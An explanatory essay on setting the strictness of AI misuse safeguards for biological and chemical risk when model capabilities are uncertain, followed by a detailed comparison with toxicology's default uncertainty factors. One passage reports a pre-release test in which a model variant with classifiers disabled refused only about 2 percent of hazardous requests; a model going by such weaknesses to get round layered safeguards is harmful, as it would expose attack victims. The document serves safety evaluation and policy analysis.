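# How conservative misuse safeguards should be when a model's capabilities are uncertain

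## The decision and the two ways of getting it wrong

Developers of large AI models test whether each new model could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, and use the results to help decide how strict its safeguards should be. The results are often inconclusive. In May 2025 the American company Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4, a language model that did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the tasks used as proxies for work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some of the outside experts who tested the model found it different in kind from anything they had tested before. These findings did not establish whether the model could help a novice build a weapon. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company released the model under stricter protections than its earlier models had, as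 a precaution, and continued to evaluate whether the model needed them. Anthropic wrote in the accompanying announcement that it might remove or adjust the protections if the model did not need them.

More testing would have helped, but the company also observed that it takes longer to determine whether a model has crossed the danger line as the model gets closer to it, which is when the answer matters most. Release schedules leave little time for longer testing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates for one recent case. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, got access to OpenAI's new model on October 26, 2026 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before OpenAI released the model.

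### Safeguards and stringency

A misuse safeguard is a measure that keeps users from deliberately causing serious harm with a model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes misuse from mistakes, where the model causes harm without knowing it, and from misalignment, where the model knowingly works against its developer's intent.

The most basic safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests. A developer can also add classifiers, separate AI systems that read requests and answers in real time and block the dangerous ones. To build the classifiers for Opus 4, Anthropic sorted uses into prohibited ones, clearly permissible ones, and ones that might be fine but relate to the danger. It then generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. Developers can also monitor conversations afterward with slower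 systems, which are more accurate than a classifier that has to keep pace with the user but act too late to stop the exchange they review.

Other safeguards concern who gets access to the model. Under vetted access, organisations that pass a check are exempt from some of the blocking. Developers also secure the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's classifiers or monitoring. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls for Opus 4, including a cap on how fast data can leave its systems. A developer can also withhold general release. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic at first considered no existing safeguards sufficient for its Mythos model and gave it to only a handful of organisations. It released a public version less than three months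 later.

These layers can fail separately, and a strong one can hide a weak one. When SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with the biology classifiers switched off, the model refused only about 2 percent of the requests in one hazardous category. Variants with the full safeguards refused every one. Users of the finished product would not have noticed the problem, but if someone had got past the classifiers, the model would have refused almost none of these requests. OpenAI corrected the refusals after SecureBio reported the problem.

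Stringency is how much a set of safeguards as a whole reduces harmful use. It is clearest when stated as a reduction factor. For example, a 100-fold reduction leaves 1 percent of the harmful use that would happen with no safeguards. This factor is hard to obtain. Red teams, who attack safeguards on the developer's behalf, can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but Shah and colleagues concede that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

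In practice, developers mostly adjust how strict their safeguards are without measuring strictness as a number. They change the threshold at which a classifier fires, or they change the release condition, meaning the form in which people get access. They can also offer the same model at two levels of strictness. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model released under two names. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards in those areas.

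The number of requests a system blocks is a poor measure of how strict it is. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier on an earlier version, Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut biology-related blocks by about 85 percent in testing, while the new classifier still generally flagged harmful requests and dual-use research. If that holds up in use, the new classifier is about as strict as the old one, although it blocks far fewer people.

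### Thresholds and uplift

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer requires stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies, nine of which had such thresholds at the end of that year. For Opus 4, the relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use one of these weapons. OpenAI set its threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats. Testers can't tell from such descriptions when to stop, so developers also have to tie each threshold to a score on some set of tests, as Shah and colleagues describe, and much of the trouble begins at this step.

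Both wordings rest on the idea of uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the other tools available to them. The size of the uplift depends on which tools the model is compared with. OpenAI's policy used the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and Google DeepMind's used a world without generative AI. Anthropic, writing about Fable 5 in 2026, described uplift as capabilities that a malicious actor "could not find anywhere else." These measures diverge over time, because a new model's uplift over what anyone can already get may shrink as other models improve, even while its uplift over the tools of 2021 keeps rising.

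Researchers can measure uplift directly, at some expense. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with minimal laboratory experience work for eight weeks on tasks that stand in for producing a virus. Of these, 76 had only the internet, and 77 also had leading language models without safety classifiers. Four people with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five without. So few people finished that the comparison could reveal very little. The researchers afterwards pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that access to a model made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

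### Capability, harm and tolerance

A developer that knew the uplift exactly would still not know how strict to be, because the harm also depends on how many people attempt an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that ten people a year try, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success with ordinary tools, and the model doubles that chance. The model then adds 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one in a century. If 1,000 people a year try, the same model adds one attack every year, and the developer would need a 100-fold reduction in harmful use to get back to one in a century. The developer would also have to judge whether one extra attack in a century is tolerable, which can't be calculated from these numbers.

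Developers know less about the second question than about the first. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it said it was still unsure how many potential attackers there were and how long they would need access to a model. The experts it consulted also stressed that making such weapons is prone to failure and often has bottleneck steps, so help with one part may or may not change the outcome.

The third question gets the least explicit treatment. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They define a risk tolerance as the maximum risk a company will accept, expressed as the probability and severity of harm. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining one, and their thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable"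 without measurable definitions. Stelling and colleagues point out that even a company that states no tolerance has one, implied by its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot easily examine it.

Disagreements are hard to resolve when people confuse how capable a model is with where the threshold should be. Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) places the model above the company's first chemical and biological threshold and below the second, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. The company held that judgement "with some uncertainty." Two months later its next model scored moderately higher, and the company again judged that the second threshold had not been crossed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what higher score would have changed it. Further tests of the model cannot answer that,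 because the position of the threshold depends on how much harm the company expects and how much it will accept.

### Uncertainty and variability

One reason an estimate of uplift can be hard to use is uncertainty, which more data could reduce. For example, the interval that Hong and colleagues report runs from the models making novices about a quarter less likely to succeed to the models more than doubling their success rate. A larger trial would narrow that interval.

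More participants would still not remove all of the doubt. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. In one part of the work, which required choosing the right materials and method, 60 people with model access got as far as requesting materials, but only 29 of them used a combination that could have worked. The models often gave bad advice, including consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. So the trial is decent evidence about mid-2025 models but much weaker evidence about their successors.

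Variability is real difference between people, which more data can describe better but not reduce. In the study by Hong and colleagues, half of the volunteers came from biological fields and about a third from other sciences or engineering. Among those who had only the internet, people who scored higher on nonverbal reasoning succeeded more often at one of the tasks. Attackers would also differ in skill, money and patience. It is less clear whether the *uplift* varies from person to person too. Hong and colleagues found no subgroup that the models helped substantially more, but they could check this on only one task and might easily have missed a moderate difference.

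A developer can respond to uncertainty by testing more or by adding a margin, which is extra strictness in case the capability estimate is wrong. Variability in users' ability means the developer must also decide whom to guard against. Safeguards that are strong enough against the average novice may be too weak against an unusually able one, even if the developer has measured the average perfectly.

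### Too weak or too strict

When safeguards are too weak, the harm falls on an attacker's victims, most of whom will never have used the model or had any say in its release. Shah and colleagues argue that developers cannot wait to see harm on this scale before deciding how to prevent it. In September 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the company said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development." This is the company's own account, and "could support" falls short of a proven weapons programme, but it does suggest that developers should not assume nobody will try to misuse their models in this way.

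Safeguards that are too strict harm legitimate users and the people who would have benefited from their work. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false positives, meaning harmless requests that a safeguard stops, and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put the share of sessions in which the safeguards fired at under 5 percent on average, but a biology student would have been blocked constantly while a programmer might never have been. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that users had benign requests blocked and that some sessions stopped mid-task. Even after the August changes, the system still passed requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, which left Fable 5 unusable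 for professional biology research and drug development.

The broad block did make the model available sooner. The company estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months, which would have affected every user. The Opus 4 precaution seems to have been a smaller burden. Its classifiers covered a narrow range of material about biological weapons, and the company expected them to catch few legitimate requests and add only moderately to computing costs. If Opus 4 did not in fact need them, little was lost. The harm done by unnecessary caution depends heavily on how well a safeguard can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

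Safeguards that are too strict are also easier to notice than safeguards that are too loose. A biologist whose question is blocked knows immediately and can complain. Inadequate safeguards look the same as adequate ones until someone gets past them, and possibly for some time afterwards. A developer that adjusts its safeguards mainly in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen them, whatever the true risk.

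### Why toxicology is a useful comparison

Toxicologists have faced a similar problem since the 1950s. It would be unethical to feed people rising daily doses of a pesticide to find out how much makes them ill, or to let attackers attempt a biological attack to find out whether a model enables one. People in both fields therefore have to set limits from indirect tests, on animals or on stand-in tasks, and decide how much to allow for the difference between test results and real-world effects. Unlike chemicals, models change while people study them, and attackers look for ways around safeguards. The models in the trial by Hong and colleagues were already about half a year old when the results appeared. But toxicologists wrote their allowance down as standard numbers, called default uncertainty factors, so others have since been able to check whether those numbers were large enough.

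## Setting a chemical exposure limit with default factors

Toxicologists usually estimate a reference dose, the amount of a chemical that a person could take in every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk of harm. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses that term, while food regulators mostly call it an acceptable or tolerable daily intake. Toxicologists calculate it by dividing a dose that did little or no visible harm to animals by a margin. In the earliest version of this method, the margin was always 100.

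### The hundredfold margin

In 1954, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, two toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), proposed dividing by 100. Companies kept asking the agency how much of a new additive they could put in food, and it needed a rule that would work for every request.

In FDA's *Oral History of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (1980), a historian asked Fitzhugh how the group had picked the number. He recalled comparing doses that were safe in animals with doses that had harmed people, for whatever food and drug ingredients the group knew about. His colleague Bert Vos remembered that 100 "seemed so extravagant that you couldn't be wrong by worse than that." Another colleague, Geoffrey Woodard, suggested they "maybe got the figure first" and justified it afterwards, and Fitzhugh agreed that this was probably part of it.

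Woodard also described a list of about 300 chemicals, for which someone had compared lethal doses in animals with a rough figure for humans. The average difference was about tenfold, and multiplying by another 10, which in Woodard's account had no data behind it, gave 100. This is weak evidence, because some chemicals must have differed by more than the average, and lethal doses are a poor guide to the effects of small amounts eaten every day for decades.

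Food companies complained that the margin was unreasonably large, but its use spread. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) reports that an expert committee of two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization, adopted the factor of 100 in 1957. The committee expected it to cover differences between species, the far larger number of people than test animals, the variety of human diseases, errors in estimating how much people eat, and the possibility that additives reinforce each other's effects. By the early 1980s, toxicologists were explaining the factor as 10 for differences between animals and humans multiplied by 10 for differences among humans. They no longer relied on it to cover mixtures, mainly because they had little data on how chemicals act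 together.

The factor stayed at 100 even though its justification had changed. In 1993 the toxicologist Renwick split each factor of 10 into smaller factors, but kept their combined product at 100 so that the scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants." Avoiding that work is a sensible administrative reason to keep the number, but it isn't evidence that 100 is the right size.

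### Choosing the point of departure

An assessor today begins by reading all the studies of a chemical and choosing the critical effect. EPA's *A Review of the Reference Dose and Reference Concentration Processes* (2002) defines this as the first adverse effect, or a known precursor of one, to appear in the most sensitive species as the dose rises. Cadmium, for example, first causes protein to appear in the urine. At higher doses the kidneys also filter less well, and at still higher doses the bones soften. The assessor reasons that a limit low enough to prevent the first effect will prevent the others too.

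That is not always safe, because the order of effects can differ between species or between short and long exposures. The review therefore recommended calculating a trial limit for every relevant effect, then choosing the one that protects against all of them.

The assessor also has to convert the animals' exposure to a continuous one. If rats breathed air containing 100 milligrams of a chemical per cubic metre for six hours a day, five days a week, the continuous equivalent is 100 × 6/24 × 5/7, or 17.9 milligrams per cubic metre.

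The assessor then needs a point of departure, the dose from which the extrapolation to humans starts. For decades this was normally the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest dose in the study at which researchers saw no significant harm. If even the lowest dose did harm, the assessor used that dose, called the lowest-observed-adverse-effect level (LOAEL).

"No observed effect" often means only that the study was too small to detect one. Suppose that none of 50 undosed rats has liver damage. By a standard one-sided statistical test, researchers would need to find damage in at least five of 50 dosed rats to call the difference significant. A dose that damaged the livers of four rats, or 8 percent, would still count as having no observed effect. With only ten rats in each group, they would need four damaged livers, so a dose that harmed 30 percent of the animals could be classified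 the same way. Martin and colleagues report that some NOAELs in real studies correspond to effects as large as 25 percent.

The NOAEL also has to be one of the doses the researchers tested. If they tested 50 and 250 and saw harm only at 250, the NOAEL is 50, whether harm begins at 60 or at 240. A laboratory that uses fewer animals is likely to report a higher NOAEL, which leads to a looser limit. Similarly, an AI trial with very few successes, like that of Hong and colleagues, can easily miss real uplift.

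Using a benchmark dose largely removes the reward for weak studies. The assessor fits a curve to the results at all the doses and picks a small response, such as 10 percent more animals affected. The benchmark dose is the dose at which the curve reaches that response. The point of departure is the lower confidence limit on that dose, usually set at 95 percent, so the true benchmark dose is probably higher.

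In an invented study with 50 rats in each group, none is affected at a dose of 0 or 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day (mg/kg/day), two are affected at 50, and 20 are affected at 250. The NOAEL is 50. One standard curve, the Weibull, gives a benchmark dose, where 10 percent of rats respond, of about 90 mg/kg/day, with a lower limit of about 60. If each group had 25 rats and the same proportions were affected, the NOAEL would still be 50 and the benchmark dose about 90, but the lower limit would fall to about 45 because a smaller study leaves more doubt about the curve. A laboratory can therefore raise its lower limit by using more animals.

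Chiu (2020) lists regulators and expert bodies in the United States and Europe, and at the World Health Organization, that between 1995 and 2012 judged the benchmark dose more scientifically valid than the NOAEL. EPA now prefers the benchmark dose, though according to its *Benchmark Dose Software* page, assessors will sometimes still need the NOAEL.

A benchmark dose is not harmless either, because it is defined as a dose at which some animals respond. Assessors commonly choose a 10 percent response rate because a typical long-term study cannot detect much less. Some people in the 2002 panel's field worried about starting from a response above 10 percent without an extra factor to bring it down, and the panel could not agree on whether to recommend one.

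### Assigning the factors

The assessor next lists the ways in which the study falls short of what a lifetime limit for humans requires, gives each gap a factor, multiplies the factors together and divides:

reference dose = point of departure ÷ (animal-to-human × human variability × short-to-lifetime study × lowest-effect-to-no-effect × incomplete database)

Each factor is usually 10, 3 or 1. The full default is 10, and a 1 means there is no gap to cover. The 3 is a rounded value for the square root of 10 (about 3.16), which is half of a tenfold factor on a logarithmic scale. Assessors therefore write the product of two 3s as 10, and the product of a 3 and a 10 as 30.

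The animal-to-human factor is 10 if the assessor knows nothing about how the species differ. It drops to 3 if the assessor has corrected for differences in how much of the chemical reaches the affected organ. In 2002 this correction was standard for inhaled chemicals but not for swallowed ones. The remaining factor of 3 is there in case human organs are more sensitive to the same amount.

The factor for human variability is nearly always 10. EPA's reviewers advised lowering it only if the data represent the most susceptible people. The agency has lowered it to 1 in a handful of cases, such as nitrate, where it had specific evidence about the vulnerability of infants.

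The next two factors depend on the study that supplied the point of departure. If the animals received the chemical for only part of their lives, say 90 days, the assessor assumes that a lifetime of exposure would do the same harm at a tenth of the dose. If the starting point is a LOAEL, the assessor typically divides by another 10, or by less if the effect at that dose was slight. The gap between the LOAEL and the NOAEL depends partly on how far apart the researchers spaced their doses, so it is an unreliable guide to the chemical's toxicity.

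The database factor accounts for missing studies, which might have shown harm at a lower dose than any existing study. With animal data, the assessor often applies a factor of 3 if either a study of exposure before birth or a two-generation reproduction study is missing, and may apply a factor of 10 if both are. The database factor overlaps with a separate rule for pesticides in the US Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which requires an additional tenfold margin for infants and children unless reliable data support a different one. The 2002 panel thought that the ordinary factors, properly applied, would cover most of the same concerns.

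Five factors of 10 would multiply to 100,000. The panel called a margin that large inappropriate, partly because the factors overlap. It recommended capping the product at 3,000, though this does not mean that 3,000 is always enough. It also advised against setting any limit that needs a full factor of 10 in four or more areas. In such cases, the assessor knows too little to derive a limit and should get more data.

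### An invented chemical

Suppose the point of departure is a NOAEL of 50 mg/kg/day from a rat study, which makes the fourth factor 1. The table shows how the reference dose changes as the rest of the evidence gets worse. The last column gives the daily amount for a 70 kg person.

| Evidence | Factors | Product | Reference dose (mg/kg/day) | Daily amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime study, all tests done | 10 × 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 35 mg |
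| 90-day study, all other tests done | 10 × 10 × 10 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 3.5 mg |
| 90-day study, reproduction study missing | 10 × 10 × 10 × 3 | 3,000 | 0.017 | 1.2 mg |
| 90-day study, reproduction and prenatal studies missing | 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 | 10,000 | No limit set | – |

The chemical is equally toxic in every row. The limit is thirty times lower in the third row than in the first only because the assessor knows less. In the fourth row, the product of the factors exceeds the ceiling.

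A manufacturer whose chemical falls in the third row has a good reason to pay for the missing studies. Suppose it does, and the lifetime study lowers the point of departure from 50 to 20 mg/kg/day. The chemical is then more toxic than the earlier data suggested, but the combined factor falls back to 100, so the reference dose rises from 0.017 to 0.2 mg/kg/day. The new studies would tighten the limit only if they put the point of departure below about 1.7 mg/kg/day, a thirtieth of the old one.

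Martin and colleagues argue that precautionary regulation should encourage better data in this way. This works only if the default factors are large enough. If skipping a reproduction study only divides the exposure limit by 3, a manufacturer that suspects the study would show harm at a tenth of the current dose can expect a higher limit by skipping it.

### Three things inside one factor

*A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects* (Chiu and Slob, 2015) separates the usual factors into an adjustment for differences that exist on average, real variability between people, and uncertainty. The margin is therefore only partly caution, and being less cautious does not by itself justify a smaller one.

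The factor of 10 for a short study has two parts. On average, animals show a given effect at a lower dose if exposure continues for a lifetime. If records of past chemicals put the average difference at twofold, for example, a factor of 2 would simply correct for it, and an assessor should apply that correction even with no wish to be cautious. The remaining factor of 5 would allow for the chance that this chemical is worse than average. A lifetime study would make both parts unnecessary. The database factor works similarly, since some kinds of study tend to give lower points of departure than others, but any single chemical may not follow the pattern.

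The animal-to-human factor also contains a correction for body size. Small animals process chemicals faster for their weight, so the same dose per kilogram is generally milder for a mouse than for a person. A common rule scales doses by body weight to the power of three quarters. EPA's reviewers calculated that, under this rule, an assessor should divide a mouse's dose per kilogram by about 7 to get the human equivalent, a rat's by about 4 and a rabbit's by about 2. If the assessor applies the default of 10 instead, the part left over for unknown differences is about 1.4 with mice, 2.5 with rats and 5 with rabbits, so the default is much more cautious with rabbits than with mice.

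Chiu and Slob assume that, after correcting for body size, humans and test animals are equally sensitive on average across chemicals. Some individual chemicals are still more toxic to people, and others to rats. Without specific data on a new chemical, the assessor cannot know which kind it is, so the variation among chemicals becomes uncertainty about that chemical.

The human variability factor is different because it includes no average adjustment. An assessor who knew exactly how many people are unusually sensitive, and by how much, would still have to divide by some factor, unless the data already came from the most sensitive people, as the nitrate data did from infants.

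A regulator therefore cannot tell from a margin of 100 alone how much of it is caution. The margin may be mostly correction, mostly protection for sensitive people or mostly allowance for ignorance, and the mix varies by chemical.

### Risk at the limit and above it

The definition of a reference dose includes the phrase "without appreciable risk", but no regulation defines how much risk is appreciable. According to Martin and colleagues, one influential proposal was a dose expected, with 95 percent confidence, to affect fewer than 1 in 100,000 people beyond those who would be ill anyway. This proposal has no legal force, and animal studies could not directly confirm that a dose meets it. Results from a study that can just detect a 10 percent response would have to be extrapolated to a response rate 10,000 times lower, and curves that fit the animal data equally well can predict very different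 risks at such low doses.

Regulators nevertheless tend to assume zero risk below the limit and some unspecified risk above it. Varshavsky, Rayasam and colleagues (2023) argue against this in *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility are considered*. Because people's health varies so much, they argue, a population may have no safe threshold even if each person does. A small exposure might be enough to cause kidney disease in someone already close to it. If they are right, exposure below the limit can still harm a few people, and dividing by 100 does not show how many.

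For exposures above the limit, an assessor can say only that risks "cannot be excluded," in Chiu and Slob's words. This matters little when people's real exposure is far below the limit, but a great deal when the limit is expensive to meet. In a hypothetical town, the water gives residents 1 mg/kg/day of the invented chemical, twice the reference dose in the first row of the table. A $50 million filter would halve the exposure. The town cannot work out how many illnesses the filter would prevent, so it cannot compare the filter with other ways of spending the money.

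The limits also can't be used to rank chemicals by how far exposures exceed them. Twice the limit in the first row is 1/50 of the dose at which the rats showed no observed harm. For a second chemical with the evidence in the third row, twice the limit is 1/1,500 of that dose. The second chemical may be the less dangerous of the two, but the missing studies might have shown otherwise.

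## Whether the default factors are the right size

Researchers check a default factor against chemicals for which they already have both of the numbers it relates. Suppose the NOAEL was 60 mg/kg/day in a 90-day rat study and 20 in a two-year study of the same chemical. The ratio is 3, so a factor of 10 would have been more than enough. A factor's coverage is the share of past cases in which it would have been large enough. Researchers can measure coverage directly for the factor between short and long studies, because laboratories often run both. For the factors that concern people, they usually lack the human data and have to find a substitute.

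### Short studies and long studies

Dourson and Stara (1983), in *Regulatory History and Experimental Support of Uncertainty (Safety) Factors*, brought together most of the evidence then available. They made 52 comparisons, in rats and dogs, between the results of studies averaging 92 days and those of two-year studies. The ratio was 2 or less in more than half of the comparisons and below 10 in about 96 percent, so a default factor of 10 looks generous. In the same experiments, the ratios of the LOAEL to the NOAEL were all 10 or less.

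The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) uses a much smaller number for short studies. In *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors*, Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2026) recommend that its assessors divide by 2, provided that the short study is reliable and the chemical does not build up in the body. They cite evaluations of 289 pesticide ingredients, in which the average ratio for rats was 2.5. Part of that gap reflects how much the rats eat rather than toxicity. Laboratories usually mix a fixed concentration of the chemical into the feed, and young rats eat more for their weight than old ones, so the average dose for male rats is 1.7 times lower in a long study than in a short one.

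Still, a factor of 2 is close to the average ratio, so it would have been too small in about half of these comparisons. For a quarter of the pesticides tested in rats, the ratio was above 5.1. Bennekou and colleagues reply that the ratio moves toward 1 when studies are well designed. If they are right, most of the apparent shortfall comes from small groups of animals and widely spaced doses, and few of these chemicals are really more dangerous over a lifetime.

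### Animals and people

The best direct comparisons between animals and people come from cancer drugs, because doctors knowingly give patients toxic doses and record what happens. Martin and colleagues summarise an analysis of 61 such drugs, which compared the dose that killed a tenth of the animals with the highest dose patients could tolerate. A factor of 10 was large enough to cover the difference for 63 percent of the drugs with mice, 81 percent with rats and 97 percent with dogs. These drugs are a poor stand-in for food additives or pesticides, because doctors inject them for short periods into very ill people.

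The alternative is to let one animal species stand in for humans. In *Assessment factors for human health risk assessment*, Vermeire and colleagues (1999) used a database of 184 substances tested in mice, rats and dogs. After correcting for body size, they found that the species were about equally sensitive on average, but that individual substances differed widely. For rats, they considered a factor of 12, which is 4 for body size multiplied by 3 for everything else. This is near the 73rd percentile, so it would have been too small for about a quarter of substances. Covering 95 percent would have required a factor of about 76.

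Some of this variation comes only from which doses the laboratories chose to test. In one study that Martin and colleagues list, of 58 compounds, researchers needed a factor of 15.5 to cover 95 percent of the compounds when they compared NOAELs in mice and rats. They needed only 5.6 when they fitted curves and compared the doses that caused the same size of effect. Coverage figures based on NOAELs are therefore probably too pessimistic. Even so, in that study a factor of 10 covered only 49 percent of compounds when extrapolating from mice to humans, and 71 percent when extrapolating from rats.

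### Differences among people

For human variability, Dourson and Stara relied on 490 experiments that measured how quickly deaths among rats rose with the dose. They calculated how much the dose would have to be cut to reduce deaths from 50 percent of the rats to 0.13 percent. A tenfold cut was enough in 92 percent of the experiments, and the average cut needed was 2.4-fold. But they pointed out that laboratory rats are much more alike than people are, and they estimated from some figures on children and adults that the human range might be 18-fold to 30-fold.

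Gaylor and Kodell (2000), in *Percentiles of the Product of Uncertainty Factors for Establishing Probabilistic Reference Doses*, also put a factor of 10 at the 92nd percentile for human variability. They used the same 490 rat experiments, so their result is not independent confirmation.

Renwick and Lazarus (1998), in *Human variability and noncancer risk assessment*, collected measurements of how fast people clear 60 compounds from the body and how strongly people respond to 49. They estimated that a factor of 10 would leave 162 people in a million unprotected, and concluded that the data supported that factor. Martin and colleagues cite the same estimate as evidence that 10 is too small, because the proposed target of 1 in 100,000 would leave only 10 people in a million unprotected. The two sides agree about the data but disagree about how many people a limit may leave unprotected.

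Whether a tenfold factor is large enough also depends on the chemical. In *Distributions of Individual Susceptibility among Humans for Toxic Effects*, Hattis, Banati and Goble (1999) calculated how many people would still be affected by a tenth of the dose that affects 5 percent, assuming that people's thresholds follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If one standard deviation is a 3.2-fold change in dose, a tenfold cut lowers the dose by two standard deviations, from 1.645 below the middle of the curve to 3.645 below it, where it would affect about 1 person in 10,000. They found slightly less risk than this for a typical chemical, but for chemicals with more human variability than 19 out of 20 others, a few people in every thousand would still be affected.

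These estimates depend on the far tail of the curve, where there are few data. The 2,700 measurements that Hattis and colleagues checked seemed to include somewhat more high-risk values than the curve predicts. Most of the data also come from healthy adults. Toxicologists allot a factor of 3.2, out of the tenfold factor, to differences in how bodies process a chemical. Martin and colleagues summarise a study of 44 drugs in which 26 percent of full-term babies in their first week and 70 percent of premature babies took more than 3.2 times as long as the average adult to clear half of the drug. No child over two months old took that long.

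More recent studies test the other half, which covers differences in how strongly people's tissues respond, by exposing cells from many people to the same chemical. *Population-Based in Vitro Hazard and Concentration–Response Assessment of Chemicals* (2015) reports tests of 179 chemicals on cells from 1,086 people. For about half of the chemicals, the median person's cells reacted at no more than about three times the concentration that affected cells from the most sensitive 1 percent of people. For some chemicals, the difference was more than tenfold. *A Population-Based Human In Vitro Approach to Quantify Inter-Individual Variability* (2022) reports similar tests on 146 cell lines, with factors from about 3 to more than 10. Both studies measured only the death of one type of blood cell, so they provide little evidence about effects on the liver or brain. Within that limit, they suggest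 that 3.2 is a middling value.

### The combined factor of 100

Researchers have also combined the ratios for species and for people to estimate how often the full factor of 100 would be enough. Blom, van Raaij and colleagues did this for the Dutch public health institute in *Factsheets for the (eco)toxicological risk assessment strategy* (2001), using an updated version of the data from Vermeire and colleagues. Martin and colleagues made a similar calculation from a 2005 study by Schneider and colleagues.

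| Analysis | Data on species | Data on people | Chemicals for which 100 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blom and colleagues | Mice, rats and dogs compared with each other | None; assumed that 10 covers 99% | 79% from mice, 88% from rats, 97% from dogs |
| Schneider and colleagues | 63 cancer drugs in animals and patients | Measurements, mostly on healthy adults | 76% from mice, 85% from rats |
| Gaylor and Kodell | Aquatic species compared with each other | The 490 rat experiments | Over 95% |

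The test animal matters a lot, because correcting for body size uses up much more of the default factor of 100 with mice than with dogs.

The estimates also differ in how they treat variation among people. Blom and colleagues rejected the rat experiments as irrelevant to human variability, found no human data they considered adequate, and assumed that a factor of 10 was nearly always enough. In the human data that Schneider and colleagues used, a factor of 44 would be needed to cover 95 percent of chemicals. The Schneider totals are still close to the Dutch ones because the cancer drugs differed less between species than the Dutch chemicals did.

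Gaylor and Kodell's figure is the hardest to defend. They assumed a median ratio of 1 for differences between species and for differences among people, which means half of all chemicals would need no allowance in each case. They also made no correction for body size.

### The case that the factors are too large

Critics who think the factors are too cautious object mainly to multiplying them. Suppose each of three factors is large enough for 95 percent of chemicals. A chemical that is unusually bad in one respect is seldom unusually bad in the other two, so the product is larger than almost any chemical requires. Blom and colleagues call this "a piling up of worst case assumptions", and it gets worse with every factor an assessor adds. In their estimates for mice, a factor of 100 covers 79 percent of chemicals, a factor of 1,000 covers 92 percent when the study is also short, and a factor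 of 10,000 covers 98 percent when it is very short.

In an example from Dourson and Stara, mice in a short study have a NOAEL of 100 mg/kg/day. Dividing by three factors of 10 gives a limit of 0.1. If the assessor instead divides by average values of 2.4 for variability, 13.3 for body size and 2 for the short study, the limit is about 1.6, or 16 times higher. Part of that difference is protection that people need, since the 2.4 comes from rats. The rest guards against several unlikely things being true of the same chemical.

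This objection is strong for the short-study factor, which covers about 96 percent of cases by itself, but weak for the animal-to-human factor. By the Dutch figures, a factor of 10 covers just under 60 percent of chemicals tested in mice, so it is not a worst-case value that would compound with others. Blom and colleagues also concede that the usual method ignores uncertainty in the NOAEL, so part of the margin may only make up for undetected harm at the starting dose.

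### The case that the factors are too small

Martin and colleagues argue that toxicologists have come to treat the defaults as worst cases, although nobody designed them that way. When Renwick split up the factors in the early 1990s, he described them as adequate. His data would have justified a factor of 10 just for differences between species in how the body processes a chemical, and he suggested an overall factor approaching 10,000 for some especially sensitive groups. Martin and colleagues calculate that 100 is too small for 15 to 20 percent of chemicals tested in rats, even without allowing for newborns or the sick.

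Their argument matters most for mixtures. Regulators mostly set limits for one chemical at a time, but people are exposed to many. In 2012 the European Commission's scientific committees advised that regulators can treat the risk from a mixture of chemicals that act in different ways as negligible if each chemical meets its intended level of protection. Martin and colleagues answer that small risks add up even when chemicals act independently. If 100 chemicals each harm 1 person in 10,000, together they harm about 1 in 100.

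They add that experiments on mammals fit a less reassuring rule, dose addition, in which one chemical can replace part of another's dose. Under this rule, ten equally potent chemicals, each at its own limit, act like one chemical at ten times its limit, which reduces a margin of 100 to 10. *Tackling the toxics in plastics packaging* (2021) also cites experiments in which chemicals caused harm together even though each was at or below the dose at which it has an effect alone.

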